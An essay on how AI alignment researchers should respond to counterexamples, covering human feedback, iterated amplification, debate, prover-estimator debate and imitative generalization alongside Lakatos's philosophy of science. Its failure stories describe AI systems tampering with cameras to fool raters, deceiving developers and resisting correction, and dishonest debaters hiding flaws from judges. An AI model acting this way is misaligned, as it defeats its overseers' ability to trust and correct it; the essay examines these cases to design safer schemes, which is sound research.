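# When to patch an AI alignment scheme and when to abandon it

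## Schemes, counterexamples and patches

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In much of this research, someone proposes an *alignment scheme*, a specific way of training or designing a system, and others look for a *counterexample*, a case in which developers follow the scheme and the system still fails. Some counterexamples come from experiments, but many are hypothetical. The proposer usually answers with a *patch*, a change to the scheme that handles the case. After enough rounds, it gets hard to tell whether the scheme is close to working or the idea behind it is wrong. Several schemes often share a central idea or assumption. Together they make up an *approach*, which researchers can keep pursuing after they abandon any one of the schemes.

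Training from human feedback is a convenient example. Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for good behavior, which works when somebody can write a formula for the reward, such as the score in a game. Nobody has a good formula for cleaning a table, and a rough one tends to produce behavior that earns the reward without satisfying anyone. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with a person. The person watches two clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model, which is a neural network that predicts reward, then learns to fit these choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips, the fit assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

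$$\hat P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

The system trains to maximize the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Even this first version contained patches. People sometimes pick the wrong clip even when the right choice is obvious, so the researchers built in the assumption that any given answer has a 10% chance of being random. A system can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so they kept collecting new comparisons throughout training.

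Both changes *repair the scheme*. Someone *drops the scheme* if they conclude that unaided people cannot judge the behavior that matters and so train on some other signal. *Dropping the approach* is a much bigger step. The approach is to have people judge what a system does, perhaps with help, and to train the system toward what they judge to be good. In his retrospective *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, contrasts this with attempts to formally specify human values or a notion like "low impact". Someone who gave up on human judgment altogether would have to try formal specification or something less conventional.

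People conflate the decisions to repair a scheme, to abandon it, and to abandon the approach behind it, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the next. Careless raters are a reason to repair the scheme. A failure that no unaided person would catch is evidence against the scheme, and only a failure that persists however much help the judges get is evidence against the approach. The boundaries between these decisions are not sharp. Christiano has said that he sees no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. Asking which assumption the counterexample breaks, and how many other schemes rely on that assumption, is more useful than arguing about whether the repaired scheme is still the same scheme.

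### The builder and the breaker

In 2021 Christiano, who had recently left the AI company OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described how he works on such schemes. He alternates between thinking of an algorithm that might produce an aligned system and thinking of a plausible story in which the algorithm fails. A scheme fails if the system ends up strategically deceiving its developers and resisting correction. It also fails if it costs so much more than ordinary training that developers would pass it over. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting models to disclose what they know, presented the method as a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*. One person can play both roles. A round goes like this:

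1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case: a hypothetical world, with the details that matter about how the model works inside and how people judge it.
3. The builder says what model the training ought to produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad model that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder may attack the scenario, either by demanding more detail until a contradiction appears or by arguing that training would find the good model after all.

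If the builder wins the last exchange, the breaker needs a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy.

Most of the skill lies in filling in the details of a story. Christiano starts with almost none: the algorithm goes wrong and something terrible follows. He asks what kind of model could have behaved well throughout training and still done that. Then he tries to refute the story, for example by asking whether a harmless model would have scored even better in training or been easier for training to find. Some stories fail this test. One of his own required a computer to simulate, atom by atom, a world containing that same computer, which is impossible, although a less extreme version survived. No one can specify every parameter of an imaginary neural network, so he accepts a story if he can't refute it after a limited number of such questions.

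He can then revise or replace the algorithm, using the failure stories he has collected as a guide to what the next one must handle. Or he can adopt an explicit assumption about the world that rules the story out, and discard every other story that violates the same assumption. If he can't find a story in which an algorithm fails, he makes the algorithm more precise, because a vague proposal is hard to break. An algorithm that is fully precise and still unbroken is ready for experiments.

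When Christiano has no failure story for a class of alignment schemes, he looks for one that would defeat every scheme in the class. He and his colleagues follow the same order. The breaker first looks for a counterexample to the whole class, and the builder supplies details only if the breaker gets stuck. This saves a lot of work, because the builder doesn't have to specify details that the counterexample doesn't depend on. When Christiano has many failure stories and no new ideas, he tries to unify the stories into a single account of why alignment might be impossible. He counts such an account as a second kind of success, because it would show which extra assumptions about the world any working approach must make.

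### From human feedback to iterated amplification

Researchers turned to human feedback because a system can satisfy a hand-written reward formula without doing what its designers intended. Christiano's story of how human feedback could fail starts from a more ambitious version, in which an AI sees the world through cameras. One model predicts what the cameras will show after any course of action, people rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for plans that lead to highly rated videos.

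If the predicting model comes to understand the world better than the raters do, some plans will gain influence over the world in ways that the model can represent but no rater would notice. An AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and make them show a fiction. Since a fiction can look better than any future that could really happen, the search will favor the plan that produces it. Christiano thought something like this was fairly likely to happen eventually, though far from certain and perhaps a long way off.

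The obvious patches are more cameras and more attentive raters. Christiano and colleagues thought these precautions were sensible but chose not to rely on them. Extra sensors may stop working once an AI's plans become sophisticated enough, and developers who must keep adding sensors to guard against their own AI are already in a dangerous position.

Iterated amplification directly addresses the raters' ignorance. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, where a person can neither demonstrate good performance nor recognize it in reasonable time. If developers instead train the system on a measurable proxy, such as user satisfaction, it may manipulate users into giving high ratings. In iterated amplification, the person works with copies of the AI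 being trained. The person breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives those to the copies, and combines their answers. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer on its own.

At first the copies give useless answers, and the AI learns only what the person can do alone. Once the AI can handle simple questions, the person can use copies of it to answer slightly harder ones, and the AI learns those too. The person and the copies together stay slightly more capable than the AI alone. If all goes well, the final system approximates the work of an enormous team of people.

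The 2018 experiments tested the training loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. Amplification learned them almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It also needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-coded program did the splitting, so the results show that the loop is stable but don't show whether people can split up the problems that matter, a limit that Christiano and colleagues pointed out.

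Christiano's counterexample to amplification concerns the step of splitting a task into pieces. An AI learns its picture of the world through a vast automated search over possible models, keeping whichever best predicts its data. That picture may cover events off camera, such as what code is running on a distant computer. The search does not seem to divide into pieces that a person could hand to assistants, so the assisted person never gains access to what it found. Developers can then either ignore the AI's picture and fall behind competitors, or use it and face the problem of tampered cameras again. The counterexample also applies to debate, a related scheme in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, so it threatens a class of schemes. It led Christiano to propose imitative generalization, which searches for models of the world that people can understand.

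The actual history did not follow this sequence neatly. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano expected problems with simple human feedback as early as 2015 and had long been interested in amplification as a way to address them. Despite these problems, he built the simpler scheme first because amplification also needs a system that can learn from expensive human judgments, and because few researchers will work on the failures of a method that nobody has implemented.

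### The worst-case standard

Under the *worst-case standard*, any plausible account of how a scheme could fail is enough to reject it, however unlikely that failure may be. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for outside ideas, acknowledges that the bad cases "may or may not come up in practice" but still asks for a strategy with no known counterexample.

Christiano and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a scheme that depends on people being able to outsmart the AI could work up to human level and break soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent a replacement. Christiano also thinks the rule makes research faster, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is usually easier than working out how it will behave in practice. Researchers can use very simple imaginary models, since a scheme designed for the worst case has to work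 for those too. They also do not have to wait for experiments or guess what future AI will look like.

In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy that survives this test at 25–50%. He said this estimate was based on a collection of optimistic intuitions, including that problems in theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why none exists. He also gave roughly even odds that theory would yield no big insights and only experiments would matter.

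Many readers find the stories unrealistic because Christiano's imaginary models reason by running a clean simulation of physics or by deducing conclusions from axioms, while real neural networks are messier. He replies that a capable network will probably do some things that resemble deduction or simulation, among much else, and that he knows of no scheme that works because a model is messy. If a technique fails on simple reasoning, he doubts that added complexity will make it work. Christiano and colleagues concede that messiness may delay a problem, so that a scheme works until models are much larger than the simple case would suggest.

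This reply seems right about schemes that are supposed to work whatever a network learns. It is weaker against a scheme that relies on some regularity in what networks learn in practice. Such a scheme could fail the worst-case test and still work for every model anyone ever builds.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, raised a different difficulty. One can always object that the designers overlooked some circumstance, that the model learned a rule that works everywhere except there, and that the circumstance then arose. This objection sounds plausible, but it would rule out every scheme. Christiano answered that he would ask what the rule is and why it leads to catastrophe in that circumstance, and he agreed that deciding when to stop asking for more detail takes judgment. Two careful people can therefore apply the same standard to the same scheme and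 disagree about whether it has failed.

### Counterexamples as evidence

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, proposed a version of the game without the harsh rule. In Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the two players cooperate. The builder argues for a conclusion that may be only probable and lists every assumption the argument needs. A builder who thinks a counterexample is far-fetched must add an explicit assumption that makes it improbable. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, but a counterexample now lowers the probability of an assumption, and the players ask whether the remaining probability is high enough.

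Demski illustrates this with coins. A builder claims that at least one flip will come up heads, and the breaker points out that they could all be tails. With ten coins, that happens about once in a thousand tries, which may be too often if the stakes are catastrophic. With billions of coins, the chance is too small to worry about. The probability of real counterexamples is harder to estimate, partly because they come in groups. One odd story may be very unlikely, but if the breaker could obviously produce fifty more like it, their combined probability may be too high to ignore.

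Suppose a safety argument needs five independent assumptions, each 95% likely. The probability that all five hold is about 77%. A counterexample that cuts one of them to 60% lowers the total to about 49%. A patch can restore some of that, but any new assumptions it needs lower the total again. A patch that supplies a second, independent argument for safety is worth more, because one assumption can then fail without defeating the whole case for safety. Demski uses "safety margin" to mean the number of assumptions that can fail while the argument still holds.

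He also warns against reading counterexamples as forecasts. Alignment researchers often raise the possibility that a system trained by reward might seize control of the reward signal. They mean only that rewards alone cannot rule out such a system, since it would score just as well in training, but outsiders conclude that they expect this to happen.

Alex Turner, a researcher who commented under Demski's post, thought that people who play the game tend to forget this. They hear about a speculative danger, reject the simple scheme, and move on to increasingly convoluted designs instead of asking which training conditions make the danger real and running an experiment. Demski replied that the builder may legitimately test an assumption, but admitted he is biased against such tests because he doubts that results from today's systems carry over to much more capable ones. Much of the disagreement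 depends on whether he is right. If present results do carry over, a counterexample on paper is mostly a suggestion for what to test next, and abandoning a scheme because of one is premature, but if they don't, such counterexamples may be the only warning developers get in time.

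## Ways to answer a single counterexample

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) examined how mathematicians respond to a counterexample to something they thought they had proved. The essay is a dialogue in which a teacher and pupils argue about one formula, and the footnotes trace many of their opinions to real mathematicians. The responses Lakatos catalogued carry over to alignment fairly well, because an alignment scheme also comes with an argument, even if only a rough one, that the trained system will do what its developers intend. A counterexample can undermine the argument, the conclusion, or both.

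### A formula, a proof and two awkward solids

A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if $V$ is the number of corners, $E$ the number of edges and $F$ the number of faces, then

$$V - E + F = 2$$

for every polyhedron he tried. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The proof that the teacher presents to the class comes from Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who published it in 1811:

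1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Only a face has gone, so the sum should now be 1. For the cube it is 8 − 12 + 5.
2. Draw diagonals until every flat shape is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum stays at 1. The cube now gives 8 − 17 + 10.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a corner, so the sum still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as it should.

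Two solids break the formula. One is a picture frame made of four mitred pieces, with four faces on the front, four on the back, four around the outside and four around the hole. It has 16 corners and 32 edges, so the sum is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The other is a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Simon Lhuilier, who described the hollow cube in 1812–13, got the idea from a friend's crystal collection, where some clear crystals had opaque ones inside.

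### Local and global counterexamples

Lakatos calls a counterexample *local* if it refutes a step of the proof and *global* if it refutes the conclusion. The picture frame and the nested cubes are both local and global. The formula is false for them, and the proof's first step fails because nobody can cut a face out of either one and stretch the rest flat.

A cube is a local counterexample to the third step. Taking a triangle from the middle of the flattened network removes a face but no edges or corners, so the sum drops by one. The formula still holds for the cube, so the fault is in the proof. The teacher repairs it by removing only triangles on the boundary. A pupil then finds an order in which removing the eighth of the cube's ten triangles also removes two edges but no corner, so the sum changes again. The teacher's final version claims only that some order of removal leaves the sum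 unchanged. Cauchy had taken this for granted, and according to Lakatos nobody offered a proof until 1941.

A counterexample can also be global without being local, meaning that it refutes the conclusion but no individual step of the proof. A cylinder, if the class accepts it as a polyhedron, has three faces, two edges and no corners, which gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 instead of 2. Yet it arguably satisfies every step of the proof as the class had worded it. The pupils who take the cylinder seriously conclude that the proof relied on an unstated assumption. Developers should conclude the same about their safety argument if a system fails even though every stated assumption was true.

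Debate, the scheme in which two AIs argue before a human judge, has counterexamples of both kinds. In the version that researchers hoped would handle very long arguments, a debater splits an argument into smaller claims, the debaters pursue one of them, and this continues until a claim is simple enough for the judge to check. The case for debate therefore depends on an honest debater being able to find the flaw in an argument they know is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how this fails. Their simplest illustration is the question of whether RSA-2048, a very large number, has smaller factors. A quick test shows that it does, but finding them is vastly harder. The dishonest debater argues that it has none by picking some number X and claiming that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't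 tell which without factoring the number, and splitting either claim again doesn't help.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate. The honest debater could point out that factoring is much harder than checking the quick test, so a failure to find an error in the dishonest argument means very little. This makes the case a local one. But the researchers were also running debates between people about physics problems, including one about icebergs, and they found cases that were global. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument of this kind for every problem they were studying, with no sign that would expose it. The judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step checks out, and can't tell whether it is sound or has a well-hidden flaw. Researchers now call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

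### Rejecting the claim or rejecting the case

One pupil wants to *surrender*, arguing that one counterexample is enough to refute Euler's formula, so the class should scrap it and try something radically different. Surrender is honest, and the pupil is right that the formula is false as Euler stated it. But it also discards a proof that works for many solids and that the class could use to find out where the formula holds.

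A researcher who surrendered after the iceberg debates would drop debate altogether. Barnes and Christiano surrendered partially, in that they had started to consider methods that rely on how a model generalizes from its data instead of on arguments that a judge can verify. If they had surrendered completely, they would have lost the repairs to debate that had already worked, along with any later protocol that used the same idea.

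Delta, another pupil, keeps the formula and rejects the counterexamples, which Lakatos calls *monster-barring*. Delta argues that a polyhedron is a surface, so the nested cubes are two polyhedra, and each satisfies the formula. To exclude the picture frame, Delta requires that through any point in space there is at least one plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. Every plane through a point in the frame's hole cuts the frame in two separate places, so it doesn't qualify. The geometer Ernest de Jonquières proposed this rule in 1890, and Lakatos wonders whether he noticed that it also excludes some dented solids that have no hole.

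An exasperated classmate asks why Delta doesn't just define a polyhedron as something that satisfies the formula. Somebody could do the same for human feedback by defining an aligned system as one whose behavior the raters approve of. The AI that tampers with its cameras would then count as aligned, because the raters like what they see. Monster-barring appears to leave the claim's scope intact, since the claim still covers every "aligned system" or every "polyhedron", but it makes the claim less useful. Developers wanted to know whether the system would deceive them, and the claim no longer has anything to do with that.

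*Monster-adjustment* keeps the definition and describes the case differently. The main example in Lakatos is the urchin, a star-shaped solid. If its faces are 12 five-pointed stars, the sum is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. If its faces are the 60 triangles that make up the points of the stars, the sum is 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Both descriptions are reasonable, and choosing the convenient one doesn't rule out the other. The picture frame needs a more strained description. Someone could insist that two invisible panes close the hole, one at the front and one at the back, and get 16 − 32 + 18 = 2. Ludwig Matthiessen did something only slightly less far-fetched in 1863, when he rescued the formula for solids with tunnels and cavities by finding hidden edges and faces in them.

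The alignment equivalent is to blame a failure of the scheme on something else. When a dishonest debater wins, a defender of debate can say that the honest debater played badly, and may be right. Barnes has said it is plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments used the wrong tactics and could have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence. Researchers can test that explanation by training better debaters and running the debates again. If they don't, defenders can give the same explanation for every future loss, and no result can count against debate.

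### Restricting the claim

The two remaining responses accept the counterexample and narrow the claim. A pupil who practises *exception-barring* says that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, which excludes the nested cubes and the picture frame. The teacher then mentions two tetrahedra joined along an edge, and the pupil has to add another exception. The longer list still fails for a small cube sitting on top of a larger one, which has no cavity or tunnel but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The pupil then retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. That claim is much safer, but it leaves out many dented solids for which the formula is true.

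Debate researchers have made a similar retreat. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, which avoids obfuscated arguments by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, instead of splitting it and pursuing one piece. For example, a debater who defends a large change to a program must document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An honest debater can then win without superhuman effort. However, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written-out argument can easily be too long for any AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The restricted scheme therefore can't handle many of the questions people wanted debate to answer.

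The teacher prefers *lemma-incorporation*, which finds the lemma, or intermediate step of the proof, that the counterexample violates and adds it to the claim as a condition. The picture frame violates the stretching step, so the new claim is that the formula holds for every polyhedron that can lie flat after losing a face. The philosopher Gregory Currie writes the original claim as $\forall x\,(Px \to Qx)$, where $Px$ means that $x$ is a polyhedron and $Qx$ that it satisfies the formula. He writes the new claim as $\forall x\,(P'x \to Qx)$, where $P'x$ means that the steps of the proof hold for $x$.

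The condition has to be exact. The stacked cubes can be stretched flat, so they satisfy the stretching condition, but the formula still fails for them. The proof breaks at the second step, because the top of the larger cube is now a ring, and a single diagonal across a ring doesn't cut it in two. One pupil proposes requiring triangular faces, but that would exclude an ordinary cube, for which the proof works. The teacher instead adds the condition that a diagonal always splits a face into two pieces, because that is the assumption that failed.

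Even an exact condition can restrict a theorem too much. If the class had made the third step of Cauchy's proof, as first stated, a condition of the theorem, the theorem would have covered only the tetrahedron. Lakatos therefore adds a rule that when a counterexample is local but not global, one should try to replace the faulty step with one that survives, without restricting the claim.

Prover-estimator debate, the new protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is probably the clearest case of lemma-incorporation in alignment. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and scores points if it can show that the estimator's probability was too high or too low. Suppose that one of 100 subclaims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 1% chance of being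 false. Whichever one the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimator's probability was off by only about one percentage point, and the prover gains almost nothing from its obfuscated argument.

The drawback is that some honest arguments are no longer rewarded either. The researchers specify that an argument must be *stable*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each answer to a subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds did. To overturn the majority, errors have to remove a quarter of the favorable studies. If a random quarter of them are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so $\rho = 4$. An argument that needs all of 1,000 subclaims to be true is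 much more fragile. If exactly one of them is wrong, at random, each has only a 1/1,000 chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails, so $\rho = 1{,}000$.

An honest prover with a stable argument can guarantee an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of times the debate splits a claim. With $\rho = 4$ and five splits, this is about 0.0002, so the estimator has to be extremely accurate or its errors will obscure the difference between honest and dishonest provers. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each split, so in practice that number has to stay small.

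Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to make their protocol useful. The protocol rejects true arguments that are unstable, but a dishonest prover gains nothing by using unstable arguments. They also had to correct their definition of stability, which used the wrong kind of probability in an earlier version of the paper. That version also had an error in its main theorem, which three of the researchers found and fixed.

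Barnes admired the mathematics but doubted that the result should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. Her original problem was to tell long, delicate, true arguments apart from false ones that look the same. Distrusting both is always safe, but it doesn't distinguish them. She seems right, so the patch doesn't solve the cases that prompted it, though developers do learn from it which true conclusions they will lose.

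### When excluding a case is legitimate

Monster-barring, exception-barring and lemma-incorporation all exclude cases. An exclusion is legitimate if someone states it as an assumption about the world that others can check without already knowing whether the scheme works. For example, anyone can see whether a solid is convex before counting its corners. But if a polyhedron is defined as whatever satisfies the formula, people have to do the count before they can tell whether a solid is a polyhedron, so the definition can't be used to predict the result.

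Christiano expects most alignment schemes to depend on assumptions that only experiments can settle. A scheme might require that models can learn to predict some aspect of human preferences easily enough. He considers this unusually easy to check, since if today's models can do something, future models probably can too. A scheme might also be affordable only if it adds little to the cost of training. Researchers may be able to show on paper that the extra cost has some limit, but they have to measure whether the aligned system costs 1.01 times as much as an ordinary one or 101 times as much.

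Stability is partly checkable in this sense. If the AIs can't find arguments that are stable and whose subclaims they can answer, the prover's average payoff falls below a known threshold, so developers can tell from the payoff whether training has succeeded. By contrast, suppose a developer answers the tampered-camera story by assuming that no AI will ever tamper with cameras unnoticed. This is a clear claim about the world, but the first evidence against it might be a successful deception. An assumption shouldn't count as a reason to exclude a failure if developers can test the assumption only by suffering that failure.

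### A failure story that fell apart and came back

Sometimes the counterexample itself is wrong. Christiano ran into this with *imitative generalization*, his proposal for getting at what an AI has learned from more data than any person could read. Training searches for a written description $z$ of how some part of the world works, perhaps with a neural network attached. It looks for the description that people find plausible and that also lets them predict the data. For data consisting of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$, it maximizes

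$$S(z) = \log P(z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, z)$$

where both probabilities are the ones a person would assign, or a model's imitation of them. Suppose that every husky in a set of dog photographs is standing on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a white lower half" fit these photographs equally well. People find the second description absurd, so the search chooses the first, and people who use it will still recognize a husky on grass.

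The hope was that a person with the right description of the world could both predict what a camera will show and work out whether somebody has tampered with it. Christiano then told a story in which this fails. The AI learns to simulate the world atom by atom. It also learns a simple way to read the data off the simulation, for instance by looking up the simulated bits in a simulated computer. Any description that predicts the data now has to include all the facts about atoms. Let $h$ be the extra information about which atoms make up people, cameras and everything else that people care about. It doesn't improve any prediction, because the atoms already determine the data. Adding it changes the score to

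$$S(z, h) = S(z) + \log P(h \mid z)$$

and the last term can't be positive. The search therefore prefers a description without $h$, which is exactly the part a person needs to tell whether the camera footage is real.

Christiano had to reject this story because the computer would have to simulate itself, which came as a temporary relief to him. Then he noticed that very little in the story depended on atoms. A real AI would have to use shortcuts for some parts of the world, but it could still think in terms that are more detailed than human concepts, or simpler but alien. Information connecting those terms to human concepts would still lower the score without improving the predictions. He concluded that something like this could really happen, and went back to looking for a way to improve or replace imitative generalization.

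He was entitled to reject the first version, since a case that can't exist isn't a counterexample, but stopping there would have been a mistake. The perfect simulation was impossible, but the failure came from the scoring rule, which gives no credit for information that people need but that isn't needed for the predictions. When someone refutes a detail of a failure story, it is worth removing that detail and checking whether the rest of the story still works.

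### A test for one patch

We can learn a lot about a single patch by asking whether it identifies the faulty assumption and whether it handles cases it was not built for. Lakatos later proposed a criterion for judging a whole series of changes.

The stretching condition passes. The teacher found it by asking why the proof fails for the picture frame, and it also excludes the nested cubes, the joined tetrahedra and the urchin. By contrast, one pupil suggests a deliberately silly condition to deal with the cylinder, that a polyhedron must have at least 17 edges. This excludes the cylinder, which has two edges, but no step of the proof depends on having 17. The condition also excludes the ordinary cube, which has 12 edges, and lets in the picture frame, which has 32.

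Adding cameras to guard against an AI that tampers with cameras also fails, because it keeps the faulty assumption that people can tell from the footage whether things are going well. Banning debate arguments about factoring would deal with the RSA-2048 example, but a judge in the physics debates would have no way to recognize which arguments to ban.

Cross-examination, one of the earlier repairs to debate, does much better. Dishonest debaters had been making vague statements and deciding later what they meant. Debate relied on each statement keeping one meaning throughout, but nothing enforced this. Barnes and Christiano enforced it by saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. A dishonest debater must therefore settle the details in advance or risk contradicting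 itself. Although the original problem didn't require it, the patch also extended debate, in theory, from questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory to questions whose full proofs may be exponentially long.

But obfuscated arguments defeated debate even with cross-examination in place. The theoretical result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power who could always find the flaw in an argument, which real debaters can't do. A patch can pass both parts of the test and still leave another faulty assumption uncorrected. So the test is better at exposing bad patches than at showing that a scheme is safe. It works best when someone other than the patch's author picks the new cases.

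## When a series of patches counts as degenerating

In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), Lakatos imagines an astronomer who sees a planet straying from the path that Newton's laws predict. The astronomer keeps Newton's laws and suggests that a second planet, too small for any existing telescope, is pulling on the first. He applies for a grant to build a bigger telescope, but three years later it shows nothing. He then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the second planet, but a satellite sent to look for the cloud doesn't find one. Next he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, and he asks for another satellite.

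Each suggestion is sensible on its own. It names a possible cause and tells observers what to look for, and finding that cause would have been a triumph for Newton's theory. If something is wrong, it shows only in the series as a whole. Lakatos therefore wanted people to judge whole series of changes, and he explained how in a 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*.

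### Hard core, protective belt and heuristic

A *research programme* is a series of theories with the same *hard core*, a few central claims that researchers have decided not to give up. The hard core of Newton's programme is his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out, astronomers can't predict what will appear in the night sky from these laws alone. They also need auxiliary hypotheses about the planets' positions, masses and speeds. Lakatos calls these hypotheses the *protective belt* because researchers protect the core by changing them when a prediction fails.

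If $H$ is the hard core, $A$ the auxiliary hypotheses and $O$ an observation that they jointly predict, then

$$(H \land A) \rightarrow O, \quad \neg O \quad \Rightarrow \quad \neg H \lor \neg A$$

A failed prediction shows that $H$ or $A$ contains a mistake, but logic alone doesn't determine which. The *negative heuristic* of a programme is the rule that researchers should blame $A$. The *positive heuristic* is a rough plan for improving $A$ that researchers have before any predictions fail.

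Newton began with a fixed sun and a single planet, both treated as points. This violated his own third law, so he let the sun and the planet revolve around their common center of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning and let the planets attract each other. In Lakatos's telling, he started to worry much about the observations only after this. He knew that the early models were false and roughly how he would replace them, so he would have learned little from a counterexample to one of them. Christiano was in a similar position when he built simple human feedback with amplification already in mind.

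### Theoretical and empirical progress

Lakatos judges a change by what it adds. His conditions are easy to put in symbols, though he doesn't do so himself. Let $C(T)$ be everything that a theory $T$ predicts, and let $U(T)$ be the part of it that no test has refuted. A change from $T_n$ to $T_{n+1}$ is *theoretically progressive* if

$$U(T_n) \subseteq C(T_{n+1}) \quad \text{and} \quad C(T_{n+1}) \setminus C(T_n) \text{ contains a novel prediction}$$

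The new theory has to keep what the old one got right and predict something that earlier knowledge made unlikely. The change is *empirically progressive* if tests confirm some of the new predictions. A series that meets both standards is progressive, and any other series is *degenerating*.

Restricting Euler's formula to convex solids fails the first condition, because it gives up correct predictions about many dented ones. The novelty requirement excludes easy successes, such as finding another white swan when one already believes that all swans are white.

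Every change has to be theoretically progressive, but Lakatos asks for confirmation only now and then. A programme can survive a long run of failed predictions if a few successful ones follow. So he can later cite the wandering planet as an example of progress, in a version of the story where observers eventually confirm each of the astronomer's guesses.

In the nineteenth century, astronomers proposed unseen bodies to explain two orbits that did not fit Newton's laws. The first was the orbit of Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to account for it, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's position. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen body, between Mercury and the sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades under the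 name Vulcan, but no reported sighting held up.

The Neptune and Vulcan patches were equally good on paper, since they came from the same heuristic and each predicted a planet that nobody had seen, but only Neptune existed. Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without Vulcan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos still thought astronomers had been right to keep Newton's theory until then. One persistent failure was not enough reason to abandon a programme that had predicted Neptune and had many other successes.

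### Three senses of "ad hoc"

Lakatos distinguishes three ways in which a change can be ad hoc. He numbers them, but descriptive labels are easier to remember.

- **Empty** (his ad hoc₁): the change predicts nothing new. His examples include monster-barring, such as redefining "polyhedron" to exclude the picture frame. This is also the ordinary meaning of an ad hoc patch, one that handles the case that prompted it and does no further work.
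- **Unconfirmed** (ad hoc₂): the change makes new predictions, but none of them comes true. Vulcan belongs here.
- **Foreign** (ad hoc₃): the change makes new predictions and some come true, but it doesn't follow from the programme's guiding idea. His example is the formula for the radiation of hot bodies that Max Planck published in 1900. Planck was unhappy with it and called it arbitrary, and Lakatos thinks he was right to be.

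Lakatos objects to foreign changes, even though their predictions succeed, because a series of them gives researchers no help with the next problem. The fixes are separate, and each was found by trial and error, so when another failure turns up researchers have to start guessing again.

### How Bohr's programme declined

The physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1913 that atoms give off light when their electrons jump between orbits. His research programme was highly progressive for about a decade, even though its foundations contradicted accepted physics. When some lines that it predicted failed to appear in the light from atoms, Wolfgang Pauli added his exclusion principle, which limits how electrons can share an atom. This was an excellent patch because it accounted for the missing lines and also reorganized the theory behind the periodic table and led to previously unknown facts.

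Lakatos describes what happened next as a decline. Bohr's theory gave a formula for the light from two-atom molecules that contained the term $m^2$. The formula didn't match the measurements, so Bohr's followers replaced $m^2$ with $m(m+1)$, only because the new term fit. The theory also predicted single lines in the light from metals such as sodium, where measurements showed pairs. In 1924 Alfred Landé introduced a special rule to produce the pairs. In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit suggested that the electron spins, although its surface would then have to move faster than light. Researchers were finding new facts faster than the programme could explain them, and some problems seemed impossible to solve within it.

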